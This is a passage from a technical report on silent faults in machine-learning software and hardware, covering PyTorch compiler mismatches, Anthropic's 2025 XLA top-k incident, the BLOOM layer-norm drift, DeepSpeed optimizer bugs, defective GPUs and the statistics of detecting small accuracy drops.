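The result is 65% too high. A test on inputs near zero, where the tangent almost equals its input, would have shown a difference of well under 1%.

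Correct C++ code generated by PyTorch can still give different results if the next compiler has the wrong settings. PyTorch compiled this code with GCC's `-funsafe-math-optimizations` option, which lets GCC regroup additions as if arithmetic were exact. Eager mode didn't use the option, so it rounded differently from the compiled code. Li and colleagues' sample contains five bugs caused by compiler settings and two caused by faults in the Triton compiler. PyTorch's developers avoided the Triton faults with a workaround or a corrected version of Triton.

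### Finding the stage at fault

When compiled and eager results differ, the user can switch off the later stages of the compiler and compare again. PyTorch has two settings for this. With `backend="eager"`, TorchDynamo captures the graph and PyTorch runs it with its normal operators. `"aot_eager"` also traces the backward pass but still generates no low-level code. If both settings give correct results and the full compiler doesn't, TorchInductor is the likely source of the error.

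PyTorch's *Nested Graph Breaks* (2026) describes a test of 82 models with and without a new feature that lets TorchDynamo handle graph breaks inside nested function calls. One image model, `vision_maskrcnn`, gave unacceptable results in training only when the feature was on. The developers attributed the failure to code generation rather than to the capture stage, where the feature operates, because `aot_eager` gave correct results with the feature on. The new graphs apparently triggered a fault that the old ones had not.

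The reported total of 81 passes out of 82 models includes five that failed the accuracy check both with and without the feature, so only 76 passed in both modes.

Random numbers complicate these comparisons. Many models randomly switch off some values during training, so two correct runs can produce different weights. In the forum thread *Torch.compile drops the performance of validation*, a user found that a compiled model did worse on validation data. Someone replied that TorchInductor and eager mode generate random numbers differently, and suggested changing a setting that controls this. The user reported that neither this change nor a newer version of PyTorch helped, which makes a real fault more likely but doesn't prove one.

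These differences matter more now that many models are trained by reinforcement learning on text they have generated themselves. Usually one program generates the text and another uses it to update the weights, and the two should assign nearly the same probabilities to each token. PyTorch (2026) cites the growth of this kind of training as a reason for its recent work on repeatable results and numerical debugging.

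### The OLMo training run

Li and colleagues' most serious example involves OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They report that a fault in `torch.compile` prevented the model from converging on a good solution during training and caused a drastic drop in performance.

The cited issue has a milder title, "OLMo in-loop evals change with torch.compile() in 2.7.0". In-loop evals are tests run at intervals during training. If the compiler affected only those tests, the scores would have been wrong but the weights could have been fine, as with the Keras model that trained correctly although its reported loss was wrong. If the fault also affected the training steps, the developers would have had to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

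Developers can tell whether the fault is in training or in the compiled evaluation by loading a checkpoint and running the tests in eager mode. A good score would mean that the weights are sound and the compiled evaluation is at fault, while a bad score would point to training. Although the title alone doesn't support the more serious possibility, Li and colleagues' account supports a fault in training.

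### Dropped tokens in Claude's responses

Compiler faults can also affect people who have never used a machine-learning library. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of worse responses. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three overlapping faults. A routing mistake sent some requests to the wrong servers, and a wrong setting made some responses include stray Thai or Chinese characters. The third fault was in XLA, the compiler that turns JAX programs into instructions for TPUs, Google's machine-learning processors.

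Claude generates text one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, keeps the most likely ones until their combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.99, and picks one of these at random. To save time, Anthropic's program found the most likely tokens with an approximate method called approximate top-k. This method may miss a few unlikely candidates, which hardly matters, but the fault in XLA sometimes made it return completely wrong results, and it could leave out the most likely token.

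Suppose the right next token has a probability of 90% and three others have 5%, 3% and 2%. If the program drops the first, the other three have to share the full probability:

| Token | Intended probability | After the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Right token | 90% | 0% |
| Second | 5% | 50% |
| Third | 3% | 30% |
| Fourth | 2% | 20% |

A token that Claude should have chosen one time in 20 would appear half the time. The program would raise no error, and the sentence might still read well. A user would see an odd word, a wrong fact or a coding mistake, all of which language models also produce when their software works correctly.

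An earlier workaround had hidden the fault. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU program occasionally dropped the most likely token when set to always choose that token, and added a workaround. Engineers later traced the problem to mismatched precision. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but XLA carried out some operations in 32 bits because TPUs handle those natively. In this 16-bit format, numbers near 0.4 are about 0.002 apart, so one operation might compute a highest probability of 0.4010 while another rounded the same token's probability to 0.4004. If the program then kept only tokens with a probability of at least 0.4010, it would drop the most likely token.

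XLA has a setting, on by default, that permits extra precision, so this mismatch was not a fault in the compiler. Anthropic describes it as expected behaviour. On 26 August 2025, the company released rewritten code that handled precision consistently and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. Removing it exposed users to the separate fault in approximate top-k, which the workaround had been masking.

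The symptom was intermittent because the fault appeared only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. A server usually processes several users' requests together, so the batch size can depend on how busy it is, which may be why the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The fault also depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether debugging tools were on. A compiler optimises neighbouring operations together, so adding a line to print a value can change the code generated for the operations around that line. Anthropic's short test program gave correct results on a CPU, which suggested the fault was in the TPU version of the compiler.

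Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and withdrew the new code for that model on 4 September. Users' complaints about Opus 3 matched the same fault, so on 12 September Anthropic withdrew the code there and added Opus 3 to the affected models in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). The company couldn't reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the code there as a precaution. It published no estimate of how many responses the compiler fault affected. The widely reported figure of 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at the worst hour refers to the routing mistake.

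Anthropic's regular evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, such as a strange word. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which the fault had appeared. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was surprised by the apparent lack of unit tests, which each check one small part of a program. A test that compared the approximate method with an exact one could have caught the fault, but only if it ran on a TPU with one of the affected batch sizes and configurations.

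For a lasting fix, Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact search, which it found was no longer as slow as before. It moved some more operations to 32-bit precision, accepting a small loss of efficiency. It also worked with Google's XLA team to fix the compiler and planned to run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve users.

Faults outside the compiler can cause similar complaints. In 2026, Anthropic described a fault in a 26 March change that was meant to clear old reasoning from Claude sessions after an hour of inactivity. The fault was in the code that managed the conversation, so comparing compiled and uncompiled versions of the model would not have revealed it.

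## Wrong results during long training runs

A wrong result during training can affect everything that follows, because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. A large run takes many thousands of steps over weeks or months. Its developers usually watch only the loss, the accuracy on some test data and the gradient norm, a measure of the gradient's overall size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries).

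### Why the loss can fall anyway

Suppose a model has a single weight w and a loss of (w − 3)² / 2. The gradient is w − 3, so the best weight is 3. Training starts at w = 0, where the loss is 4.5. If a fault adds 0.3 to every gradient, the weight settles where w − 3 + 0.3 = 0, at 2.7. The loss there is 0.045, a fall of 99%, so the loss curve looks like that of a successful run. We know that this model could have reached a loss of 0, but nobody knows the lowest achievable loss for a real model.

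If the fault occurs only once and moves the weight by 1, later steps return it to 3, leaving no damage. Large models are less predictable because many different sets of weights give a similar loss, and one error can steer training from one set towards another.

A falling loss shows that the model is fitting the tokens it receives (Wen, Wang et al., *Plumbline*, 2026). It doesn't show that these are the right tokens or that the optimizer applied the right update.

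The gradient norm can itself be wrong. Training programs often add up the gradients of several small batches, called microbatches, before each update. DeepSpeed's *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm* corrected a fault that occurred when the library moved gradients to main memory to save space on the GPU. The library copied only the first microbatch's gradients, so the reported norm was too small.

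Some problems take days to appear. *BloombergGPT* (2023), a paper on a language model for finance, reports that the gradient norm began to rise steadily after about 12,000 steps, or four and a half days. The team restarted from step 10,800 several times with changes such as a lower learning rate and more precise arithmetic near the output. In conference slides, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues list the cause as weight decay that the program wrongly applied to every parameter. Weight decay pulls weights slightly towards zero at each step, but the Bloomberg team found that some of the affected weights first shrank and then suddenly grew, which that pull can't easily explain.

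Small rounding errors can also disrupt training. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a run that diverged after about 8 trillion tokens. The developers attributed this to adding up the output layer's gradients in 16 bits instead of 32, a change they had made for speed. In the 16-bit format they used, the numbers just above 256 are 2 apart, so 256 + 0.9 rounds back to 256. Adding 0.9 to 256 a hundred times still gives 256 instead of 346. The lower precision was a design choice, not a fault, but a library that lowered it by mistake would cause the same symptom.

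### The BLOOM training run

BLOOM is a language model with 176 billion parameters from BigScience, an international research project. According to BigScience (2022), training started on 11 March 2022, and one copy of the model took up 48 GPUs. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* reports that training used 384 GPUs, enough for eight copies, and took about three and a half months.

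The model was too large for one GPU, so the software divided it, in part by splitting each of the larger layers among a group of GPUs (tensor parallelism). The layer norms, which rescale intermediate results, hold less than 1% of the weights, so the software left them whole and every GPU in a group kept its own copy. The copies started out equal and should have received equal gradients, which would have kept them equal throughout training.

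The fault was in gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update. If the gradient norm exceeds a limit, the optimizer scales all gradients down so that the norm equals the limit. *BLOOM* (2022), the model's paper, gives this limit as 1.0. With a norm of 4, for example, the optimizer should multiply every gradient by 1/4.

DeepSpeed's optimizer for 16-bit training computes the norm of the gradients and clips them. Every GPU in a group has a copy of each layer norm's gradient, so the optimizer should count that gradient once in the norm but clip every copy. According to Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, the code removed the duplicates when clipping, so it clipped the layer-norm gradients only on the first rank of each group.

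Suppose the norm is 4 and the gradient of one layer-norm weight is 0.8. With simple gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.01, a weight of 1 changes as follows:

- Rank 0 clips the gradient to 0.2, and the weight becomes 1 − 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.998.
- Rank 1 uses the full 0.8, and the weight becomes 1 − 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.992.

BLOOM was trained with Adam, which rescales gradients, so the actual differences would have been a different size. But no later step compared or averaged the copies, so they could keep drifting apart.

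The loss looked normal, probably because each GPU always used its own copy and the other weights could adapt to the differences. The damage would have become obvious when someone merged the pieces of the model into one file, which stores only one value for each weight. Merging happens when training ends, or earlier if the team has to split the model differently, for example after losing a GPU.

The team found the problem after about 10 days, while investigating another error. By then the run had used at most about 92,000 GPU-hours (10 days × 24 hours × 384 GPUs), about 9% of the roughly one million that the whole run took. By comparison, *BLOOM* reports that a deadlock in PyTorch's data loader and a lack of disk space stopped training for only 5 to 10 hours each time.

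Jiang, Zhou and colleagues give conflicting figures for how long the repair took. They write in their paper that diagnosing and resolving the problem took 12 days, but elsewhere in it that merging the weights and limiting the damage took 9 days on top of the first 10. In their slides, they give four days for diagnosis and repair. The dates of the code changes best fit the four-day figure. Ten days after the start was 21 March, and thomasw21 (2022), in *Sync layer norm*, was working on a repair on 24 and 25 March. The longer figures may include later clean-up.

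This workaround averaged the layer-norm weights across the group each time the model used them. In its first version, the function that added up the copies also overwrote the stored weights with the sum. If two ranks held 1.0 and 1.2, the first pass would correctly use 2.2 / 2 = 1.1, but both ranks would then store 2.2. The next pass would use 4.4 / 2 = 2.2, twice the right value. The developer noticed this during review and made the code copy the weights before adding them.

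DeepSpeed's *bf16+pipeline parallelism*, number 1801, is a code change, though people often cite it as the issue for the original fault. Its log starts with work to get 16-bit training running and later includes the entry "Also clip all tp rank parameters", where "tp" stands for tensor parallelism. BLOOM therefore seems to have been trained with an unfinished version of the optimizer, and the version that DeepSpeed merged already contained the correction.

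To measure the harm, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues reproduced the fault in a small language model split across four tensor-parallel ranks. Merging the drifted copies raised the loss on test data by 2.74% after 2,000 steps and by 4.67%, or 0.047, after 4,000 steps. At 4,000 steps, the merged model gave the correct next token about 4.6% less probability on average (a geometric mean). The damage grew with the number of steps, but two measurements on one small model aren't enough to estimate how much BLOOM would have lost after three months. The BLOOM team also had most of the run left, so the model had time to recover.

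### A later fault in the same optimizer

In 2026, DeepSpeed's developers corrected another silent fault in this optimizer. According to *Fix BF16_Optimizer last-microbatch grad leak under ZeRO-1*, in one configuration the library averaged the gradients across ranks before it had added those from the last microbatch.

Suppose there are two ranks, and the last microbatch gives a gradient of 1 on rank 0 and 3 on rank 1. Both ranks should use the average, 2, but with the fault, rank 0 uses 1 and rank 1 uses 3. Each rank then updates its own part of the model and sends the new weights to the other. Both ranks end the step with the same weights, so comparing their copies at that point would not reveal this fault, although it would have revealed the BLOOM fault.

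With N ranks and A microbatches per step, each weight missed this share of the data:

(N − 1) / N × 1 / A

For 8 ranks and 4 microbatches, that is 7/8 × 1/4, or about 22%.

The fault came to light because the results depended on a setting that should hardly matter. A user can process 64 examples on two GPUs as 16 microbatches of 2 per GPU or as 4 microbatches of 8. The update should be the same apart from rounding. In a test of ten steps, the two versions gave these training losses:

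| | 16 microbatches | 4 microbatches |
|---|---|---|
| With the fault | 6.896 | 6.999 |
| After the fix | 6.9057 | 6.9059 |

The faulty run with 16 microbatches had a slightly lower loss than either correct run, so a developer judging by the loss would have preferred it. Ten steps are too few to show whether the model would have ended up better or worse.

### Where 88 silent training errors came from

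Jiang, Zhou and colleagues studied 88 silent training errors before building TrainCheck, a tool that checks training programs while they run. They searched closed GitHub issues for "correctness" or "silent", and forum posts for "silent" or "bug". They also read papers and articles about large training runs. They picked cases that were well documented, had a clear cause, seemed reproducible and had a substantial impact. Of the 88 cases, 70 came from GitHub, 16 from forums and 2 from industrial reports.

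| Where the cause was | Share | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User code | 32% | The program never clears old gradients |
| Framework | 32% | The library's Python code contains a mistake in the training logic |
| Mathematical operators | 12% | A matrix multiplication gives an inaccurate result |
| Hardware | 12% | A faulty device or driver corrupts memory or communication |
| Compiler | 8% | PyTorch's compiler translates the program incorrectly |
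| Other | 4% | |

Library code, meaning frameworks, operators and compilers, caused 52% of these errors. User mistakes can look much the same. In one case, a program resized images to 1024×1024 pixels instead of 224×224. The model had to process about 21 times as many pixels, but its loss and accuracy kept changing as if training were working.

The sample was hand-picked, so it can't show how common each cause is. The researchers left out errors that nobody had explained, and hardware defects may be especially likely to stay unexplained because few users can test their GPUs thoroughly. Errors that nobody noticed are also missing. Even in a random sample of 88, a share of 32% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The study also uses "silent" more loosely than this report does, since its user errors include poor design choices that made the loss explode.

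Wen and colleagues avoided some of these problems by testing software instead of collecting reports. In September and October 2026, they checked three training frameworks with five newly released models and found 61 problems. Of these, 32 (52%) were silent, meaning the program continued without an error while the loss fell. Wrong results made up 24.3% of Chen and colleagues' sample. The difference supports the suspicion that public records understate silent faults. But code for new models has had few users, and a system that looks for silent problems will find more of them, so 52% is probably too high for mature code.

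### Defective hardware that looks like a software fault

A GPU can compute a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Meta attributed six interruptions to such corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* by Ma, Pei and colleagues.

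Defective hardware can cause symptoms that closely resemble those of a library fault. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance in *SDCs in the Wild*. In one case, a GPU miscalculated the remainder that should have kept token numbers within the vocabulary. The program then looked up a row outside the embedding table and stopped with a segmentation fault. The code was correct both where it crashed and where it calculated the remainder.

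In another case, engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint. The loss jumped sharply in at least six of them, at different steps, while others ran normally. An ordinary coding mistake would tend to cause failures at the same step each time. Irregular failures can come from defective hardware, but they don't prove it, because a software fault that depends on timing can also cause them.

Standard hardware checks often miss these defects. Zheng and colleagues found nothing unusual in the GPUs' temperatures, clock speeds or counts of memory errors. Generic stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs, because many failed only with particular operators, number formats and input values. A GPU can also become defective after passing its first tests. Only a quarter of the cases appeared before the GPUs went into service, and 40% appeared after about a year.

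Watching the loss and gradient norm revealed only 25% of the defective GPUs. In a separate test with artificial errors, watching the loss revealed 16% of the errors, on average 127 steps after they occurred.

Ma, Pei and colleagues studied how such errors affect a model by pairing each of 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests with a healthy one and training the same model on both. When they reset the weights to the healthy machine's values after every step, the gradient error in any one step was at most 5.1% of the gradient's size. When they let the errors accumulate, the loss stayed nearly identical on the two machines, but the weights drifted apart.

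The amount of drift is a poor measure of how much harm the errors do. On most machines, the weights drifted at similar rates, although some machines made errors far more often than others. The researchers think that even a small error can push training onto a different path, after which the weights keep moving apart without further errors. Two healthy runs also end up with different weights if they process the data in a different order.

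Fine-tuning, in which a trained model learns a more specific task, occasionally gave much worse results. On CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension task, the healthy machine produced a model with 90.79% accuracy. Models from 14 of the 15 defective machines came within about a percentage point of this, but the model from the other scored zero. The loss had jumped on three machines. Training had time to recover on two of them, but on the third the jump came near the end.

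Each of these experiments ran entirely on one defective machine. In a job with thousands of GPUs, correct gradients from other machines would dilute the errors, but the job would also last much longer.

### Replaying the same step on other machines

The most direct way to tell a hardware defect from a software fault is to repeat the computation on different machines. A software fault should give the same wrong numbers on all of them, while a hardware defect should affect only the machine that has it. Repeating the BLOOM run on other GPUs, for example, would have made the layer norms drift apart in the same way.

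The comparison works only if healthy machines give identical results down to the last bit, so the program must reuse the same checkpoint, data and random numbers, and add values in the same order. ByteDance fixes the choice of kernels and the order of communication in both normal training and replays. Zheng and colleagues report that this changes the time per step by less than 0.01%.

When the loss jumps or a suspicious error occurs, their system works as follows:

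1. It reloads the latest checkpoint and divides the GPUs into two halves, each able to run the model.
2. Both halves process the same data again, usually for fewer than 100 steps.
3. Each half computes short fingerprints of the tensors that pass between parts of the model.
4. If the fingerprints differ, a third set of healthy machines repeats the work to show which half is wrong.
5. The system removes the suspect group of machines, and training resumes from a verified checkpoint.
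6. Engineers replay the bad step on the suspect group and a healthy one, and compare every tensor. The first one that differs leads to the defective GPU.

Training can resume within an hour, because the last step happens separately. The possible outcomes point to different causes:

| Result of the replay | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Every machine gives the same wrong numbers | A software fault, bad data or an unstable training setup |
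| One machine repeatedly differs from the rest | Defective hardware |
| Results vary even on healthy machines | Random or timing-dependent behaviour in the software |
| All results match and the problem does not return | Unclear, since an occasional defect may not have recurred |

The machines should have the same model of GPU, because a library may choose different kernels for different models. Engineers also can't simply replay the job on fewer GPUs with a different setup. In one of ByteDance's tests, moving between 64 and 128 healthy GPUs changed the loss more than adding a defective GPU did. Checking the output of every kernel made the program almost eight times slower, and heavy monitoring made two defective GPUs produce fewer errors.

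By the time the paper appeared, the system had found 40 defective GPUs. Zheng and colleagues report that it detected all the confirmed cases in their comparison, but that count would exclude any unconfirmed defective GPUs. The system detected 91% of artificial errors.

A replay that shows no fault is weak evidence that the hardware is healthy. If a defect appears in 1% of replays, there is a 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% chance that 100 independent replays will all look normal. Some of ByteDance's GPUs failed in as few as one replay in 100 million. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend saving the exact data and checkpoint that triggered the alarm, so engineers can continue replaying them after the main job moves to other machines.

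## Why silent faults are harder to notice than crashes

Someone has to notice a fault before anyone can diagnose it. Engineers, for example, replay a training step on other machines only once they suspect something is wrong. A developer then has to understand the cause before repairing the fault. A fault can be easy to deal with at one stage and hard at another.

Silent faults are usually harder to notice than crashes because the user may not know the right answer, test scores are noisy, and a model can adapt to a fault during training. Users also tend to suspect their own code first, which mainly delays diagnosis.

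### A wrong number needs a reference

Unlike a crash, a wrong number has to be checked against the right one, which the library's users don't already have and which can take a lot of computation to get. Suppose a library multiplies two 1,000×1,000 matrices and gets one of the million entries wrong. Recomputing one entry takes 1,000 multiplications, so recomputing all of them takes a billion, as many as the original calculation.

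An exception is a less clear sign of a fault than a native crash, because raising one can be correct. For example, PyTorch's `clamp` function, which limits numbers to a range, once returned an empty tensor if the user gave neither a minimum nor a maximum. The developers fixed this fault by making the function raise an error instead.

*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* sorts silent bugs into nine types and classifies eight as lacking a general oracle, meaning a check for correct behavior that works without knowledge of the particular function. The last column of the table shows how many bugs of each type the paper's tool, TransFuzz, found in PyTorch.

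| Type of silent bug | General oracle? | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong gradient | Yes | 1 |
| CPU and GPU disagree | Partial | 1 |
| Eager and compiled execution disagree | Partial | 1 |
| Eager execution and PyTorch's older compiler disagree | Partial | 1 |
| Wrong output | No | 4 |
| Function doesn't work as expected | No | 14 |
| Wrong displayed message | No | 7 |
| Slow or wasteful | No | 1 |
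| Wrong save or reload | No | 1 |

A gradient has a general oracle because a tester can change the input slightly, measure how much the output changes, and compare that change with what the gradient predicts. But if the function is wrong, its gradient may still match it. The three "partial" types have an oracle that detects numerical differences but misses other unintended behaviour. If we counted partial oracles as sufficient, only five of the nine types would lack an oracle.

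### Borrowing oracles from old bugs

TransFuzz relies on the idea that functions with similar purposes tend to have similar faults. It works in four steps:

1. An LLM reads old PyTorch issues and their fixes. From each, it extracts the faulty function, the conditions that triggered the fault and a test that reveals it. The researchers used 7,466 issues.
2. The tool finds functions with a similar purpose by comparing short descriptions of what they do.
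3. An LLM adapts the conditions and the test to the new function, and the tool runs the resulting program.
4. If the test reports a bug, an LLM checks whether the symptom matches the old one, whether the test would also fail on correct code, and whether the reason for calling the old behaviour a bug still applies.

The checks in step 4 matter because an oracle that is right for one function can be wrong for a similar one. In one old issue, compiled multiplication gave different results for a × b and b × a, which is clearly a fault. TransFuzz applied the same test to `fmod`, the remainder after division. The remainder of 7 divided by 3 is 1, and that of 3 divided by 7 is 3, so the test failed even though `fmod` was working correctly, and the checks filtered this case out.

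The tool found 31 silent bugs in PyTorch 2.6 and 2.7. The researchers report that 23 of them (74%) had existed for more than three years, and that comparing CPU and GPU results would have missed 30 (96%).

These figures show that silent bugs can survive for years in a heavily used library. However, the 31 bugs came from fewer than 20 issue reports, because one report often covered several related functions. Many were in rarely used features, such as setting random seeds for Intel GPUs in compiled code, so some may have survived because hardly anyone triggered them. Only a few involved a wrong number, and seven were misleading messages, which a comparison of numerical results could not be expected to catch.

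The tool also found 25 unreported crashes in PyTorch. A crash is obvious to the person whose program stops, but it too can go unnoticed until someone uses the input that causes it.

Even when two runs of the same computation give different results, it can take an expert to tell whether either is wrong. The testing tool TransFuzz produced 35,909 test programs, and the whole PyTorch experiment cost about $89 in LLM usage, but interpreting the results was harder. About 29% of the bugs that the tool reported were false alarms. In one case, an attention function gave different gradients in eager and compiled mode. PyTorch's developers first marked the report as high priority, then concluded after several rounds of discussion that the difference was acceptable rounding. *Testing Deep Learning Libraries via Neurosymbolic Constraint Learning* describes a CPU–GPU mismatch in another library function,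 which its developers rejected as a bug for the same reason.

### How many questions it takes to see a one-point fall

A user who can't check individual numbers can still check the model's accuracy on a set of test questions. Suppose a library upgrade contains a fault that lowers accuracy from 70% to 69%. The user tests the old and new versions on separate sets of n questions.

If a model answers a share p of questions correctly, the variance of its score on one question is p(1 − p), or 0.21 for p = 0.7. The difference between the two measured accuracies then has a standard error of

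SE = √(2p(1 − p) / n).

The usual 5% significance level means that the user raises a false alarm in 5% of comparisons between equally good versions. To achieve this, the measured difference has to exceed 1.96 SE. To detect a real fall 80% of the time, the fall has to be another 0.84 SE larger. Setting the fall δ equal to (1.96 + 0.84) SE and solving for n gives

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ² = 7.84 × 0.42 / 0.01² ≈ 33,000 questions per version.

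Most benchmarks are much smaller. The smallest drop that this test would detect 80% of the time is 5.7 points with 1,000 questions and 2.6 points with 5,000. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing models, similarly warns that a two-point gap on a few thousand questions is often within the noise.

Real tests can be noisier than the formula suggests because the formula assumes that questions are independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. A model that misunderstands a passage is likely to get several of its questions wrong. Accounting for this roughly tripled the standard error, so such a test would need about nine times as many questions to reach the same precision. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a recent finding by Messing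 that the standard errors in typical LLM evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

Testing more often doesn't solve the problem either. A team that ran this comparison every day would get a false alarm about every 20 days, and half of these would look like improvements. Developers who see many false alarms may start to ignore small drops.

### Asking both versions the same questions

The user can do much better by giving both versions the same questions. Hard questions then lower both scores equally, and only the questions on which the versions differ carry any information. If f is the share of questions whose score flips from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the formula becomes approximately

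n ≈ 7.84 × f / δ².

| Comparison | Questions needed to detect a one-point fall |
|---|---|
| Different questions for each version | 33,000 |
| Same questions, 10% flip | 7,800 |
| Same questions, 3% flip | 2,400 |

For example, suppose 300 of 10,000 answers flip, 200 from right to wrong and 100 from wrong to right, so accuracy falls by one point. If the two versions were tested on separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be 0.65 points and the fall would not be significant. But when both versions answer the same questions and are equally good, about 150 of the flips should go each way, with a standard deviation of about 9. The 200 flips from right to wrong are almost six standard deviations above 150.

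In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) applied this method to language models. They first reran one Llama model in four ways that in theory should make no difference: with the same command, with different software, on one GPU instead of eight, and on an older type of GPU. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the scores flipped, although the model made no random choices. Overall accuracy stayed within 0.14 points of the original, and the test correctly found no decline. An engineer who treated every changed answer as a sign of a fault would have investigated all four runs unnecessarily.

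The researchers then used 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers in the model's attention layers. Accuracy fell by 0.79 points, which the test detected easily with about 25,000 questions. In a larger model, the same change lowered accuracy by only 0.29 points. The test flagged this too, but narrowly. Kübler and colleagues combine three tests and flag a model if any one is significant, and here one of the three was not. By the formula above, reliably detecting such a fall at that model's flip rate of about 4% takes about 39,000 questions.

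They also shortened the tests by running the original model ten times with some randomness and removing the questions whose score never changed. This cut a benchmark of 12,000 questions almost in half and kept most of the flips that mattered.

Comparing versions requires an older version without the fault. Testing on more questions also can't remove the variation between training runs. Jia, Zhong and colleagues, in *How Do Injected Bugs Affect Deep Learning?*, cite an earlier finding that identical training runs can differ by around 10% in accuracy. Even if the standard deviation between runs is only one percentage point, the user would need about 16 complete training runs per version (7.84 × 2 ≈ 16) to detect a one-point fall. That may be possible for a small image classifier, but training a large language model 32 times to test a library upgrade would be impractical.

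According to Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, a silent error can take hours or days to show clearly in the loss or accuracy of a single long run.

### Models that learn around a fault

In ordinary software, a wrong calculation usually stays wrong because the instructions are fixed, but training can adjust a model's weights to compensate for the error. Suppose the right answer is y = 6x, and a model with a single weight w should compute wx. A fault in the library doubles the result, so the model computes 2wx. Training then finds w = 3 instead of 6, and every prediction is correct. The fault becomes visible only if someone fixes it and the user upgrades the library. The trained model then computes 3x, which is half the right answer, and the user may well blame the upgrade.

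Around 2021, Jia, Zhong and colleagues tested how often faults leave a model's accuracy almost unchanged. They used TensorFlow 1.15, an old version of Keras, and Theano, which its original developers had already stopped working on. They took three programs that learn to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then used a tool to create 1,832 faulty versions. Each version had one small change to a program or library, such as replacing a plus with a minus or `True` with `False`.

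| Library | Ran normally | Crashed | Hung | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theano | 297 (57%) | 217 | 3 | 517 |
| TensorFlow | 266 (58%) | 195 | 0 | 461 |
| Keras | 538 (63%) | 315 | 1 | 854 |
| All | 1,101 (60%) | 727 | 4 | 1,832 |

The versions that ran normally had a median accuracy close to that of the original programs. There were 151 normal runs for every 100 crashes, a higher ratio of silent faults to crashes than in any of the issue-tracker studies. The researchers suggest that studies of real bugs miss many such faults because nobody detects them.

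However, the experiment doesn't show that the models learned to compensate for all 1,101 faults. Some changes had no effect. In one case, the altered condition sent the program down the wrong branch, but both branches contained the same calculation. Other changes affected something besides accuracy. One halved the batch size from 64 to 32, which increased the training time from about 60 to 100 seconds. The researchers didn't count how many faults had no effect and how many the training process compensated for.

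They also ran each faulty version only once, so they could easily have missed a small loss of accuracy. One version scored higher than most of the original runs, but the advantage disappeared when they ran it ten more times. A developer who had made that change on purpose might have reported it as an improvement.

Some of the faults seriously reduced accuracy, including switching off a layer's activation function (which lets a network learn more than straight-line relationships) and raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 1.001. The experiment therefore supports the limited conclusion that many small coding mistakes leave accuracy close to normal, for several different reasons.

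More recent experiments with artificial faults don't show how often models adapt to them. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) also plants faults in training programs, but it discards those that lower accuracy by less than 10 percentage points. This makes sense for a study of repair tools, which need a visible problem, but it removes the faults that a model can learn to compensate for. The ByteDance test with artificial hardware errors, most of which didn't show up in the loss, is more relevant, but a brief hardware error is different from a fault that affects every step.

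### Suspecting one's own code

A user who notices a poor result still has to work out where it came from. Tambon and colleagues point out that without an error message, users may assume the mistake is in their own program. This is often sensible. *torchtest2* examined nine silent bugs from a published collection of PyTorch problems. Six were outside the model, in code that, for example, shuffled the inputs and labels separately or never reset a running total of the loss. A library can't prevent most mistakes of this kind. In the collection of 88 silent training errors, user code caused as many as frameworks did.

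When the library is at fault, checking one's own code first can delay the diagnosis. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues describe how developers change settings and rerun the job to see whether the problem goes away, while the real cause is elsewhere. A change can even hide the fault by chance. Suppose a library doubles every gradient, and the user trains with simple gradient descent. Each step is then twice the intended size, and training becomes unstable. Halving the learning rate cancels the fault exactly, so the user concludes that the old learning rate was too high and never reports a bug.

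A traceback can mislead users, but it gives them a place to start debugging. Someone whose model is 2% less accurate than expected has no such starting point.

### Silent faults that are obvious or harmless

Some silent faults are easy to notice. In the injected-fault experiment, one version reported an accuracy of 884,543, because the change had replaced a division with a multiplication. The researchers counted this as a normal run because the program printed no error.

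Kübler and colleagues found a more realistic case when they tested a compressed version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Its accuracy in vLLM was 17.7%, compared with 57.2% for the original. This fault was easy to notice, because detecting a drop that large takes only about 20 questions per version, even without pairing. A spot check in a second library, Transformers, quickly narrowed down the cause. The same compressed model showed a much smaller drop there, so they suspect a bug in vLLM.

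Other silent faults, such as the Keras bugs that affected only the display, do little harm. But they can still waste time if they coincide with another problem. Tambon and colleagues describe a case where Keras reports a wrong output shape. A user whose model performs badly for some other reason may see the wrong shape, assume it is the cause and spend hours investigating it.

### When a crash is harder to diagnose

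Being easy to notice doesn't make a fault easy to diagnose:

| Problem | Noticing it | Diagnosing it |
|---|---|---|
| CuPy returns 1 instead of 257 | Hard without a second library or a hand calculation | Easy, because one line reproduces it |
| A missing guard in PyTorch's compiler stops all weight updates | Fairly easy, because the model stops improving | Hard, because the trigger may be thousands of steps earlier |
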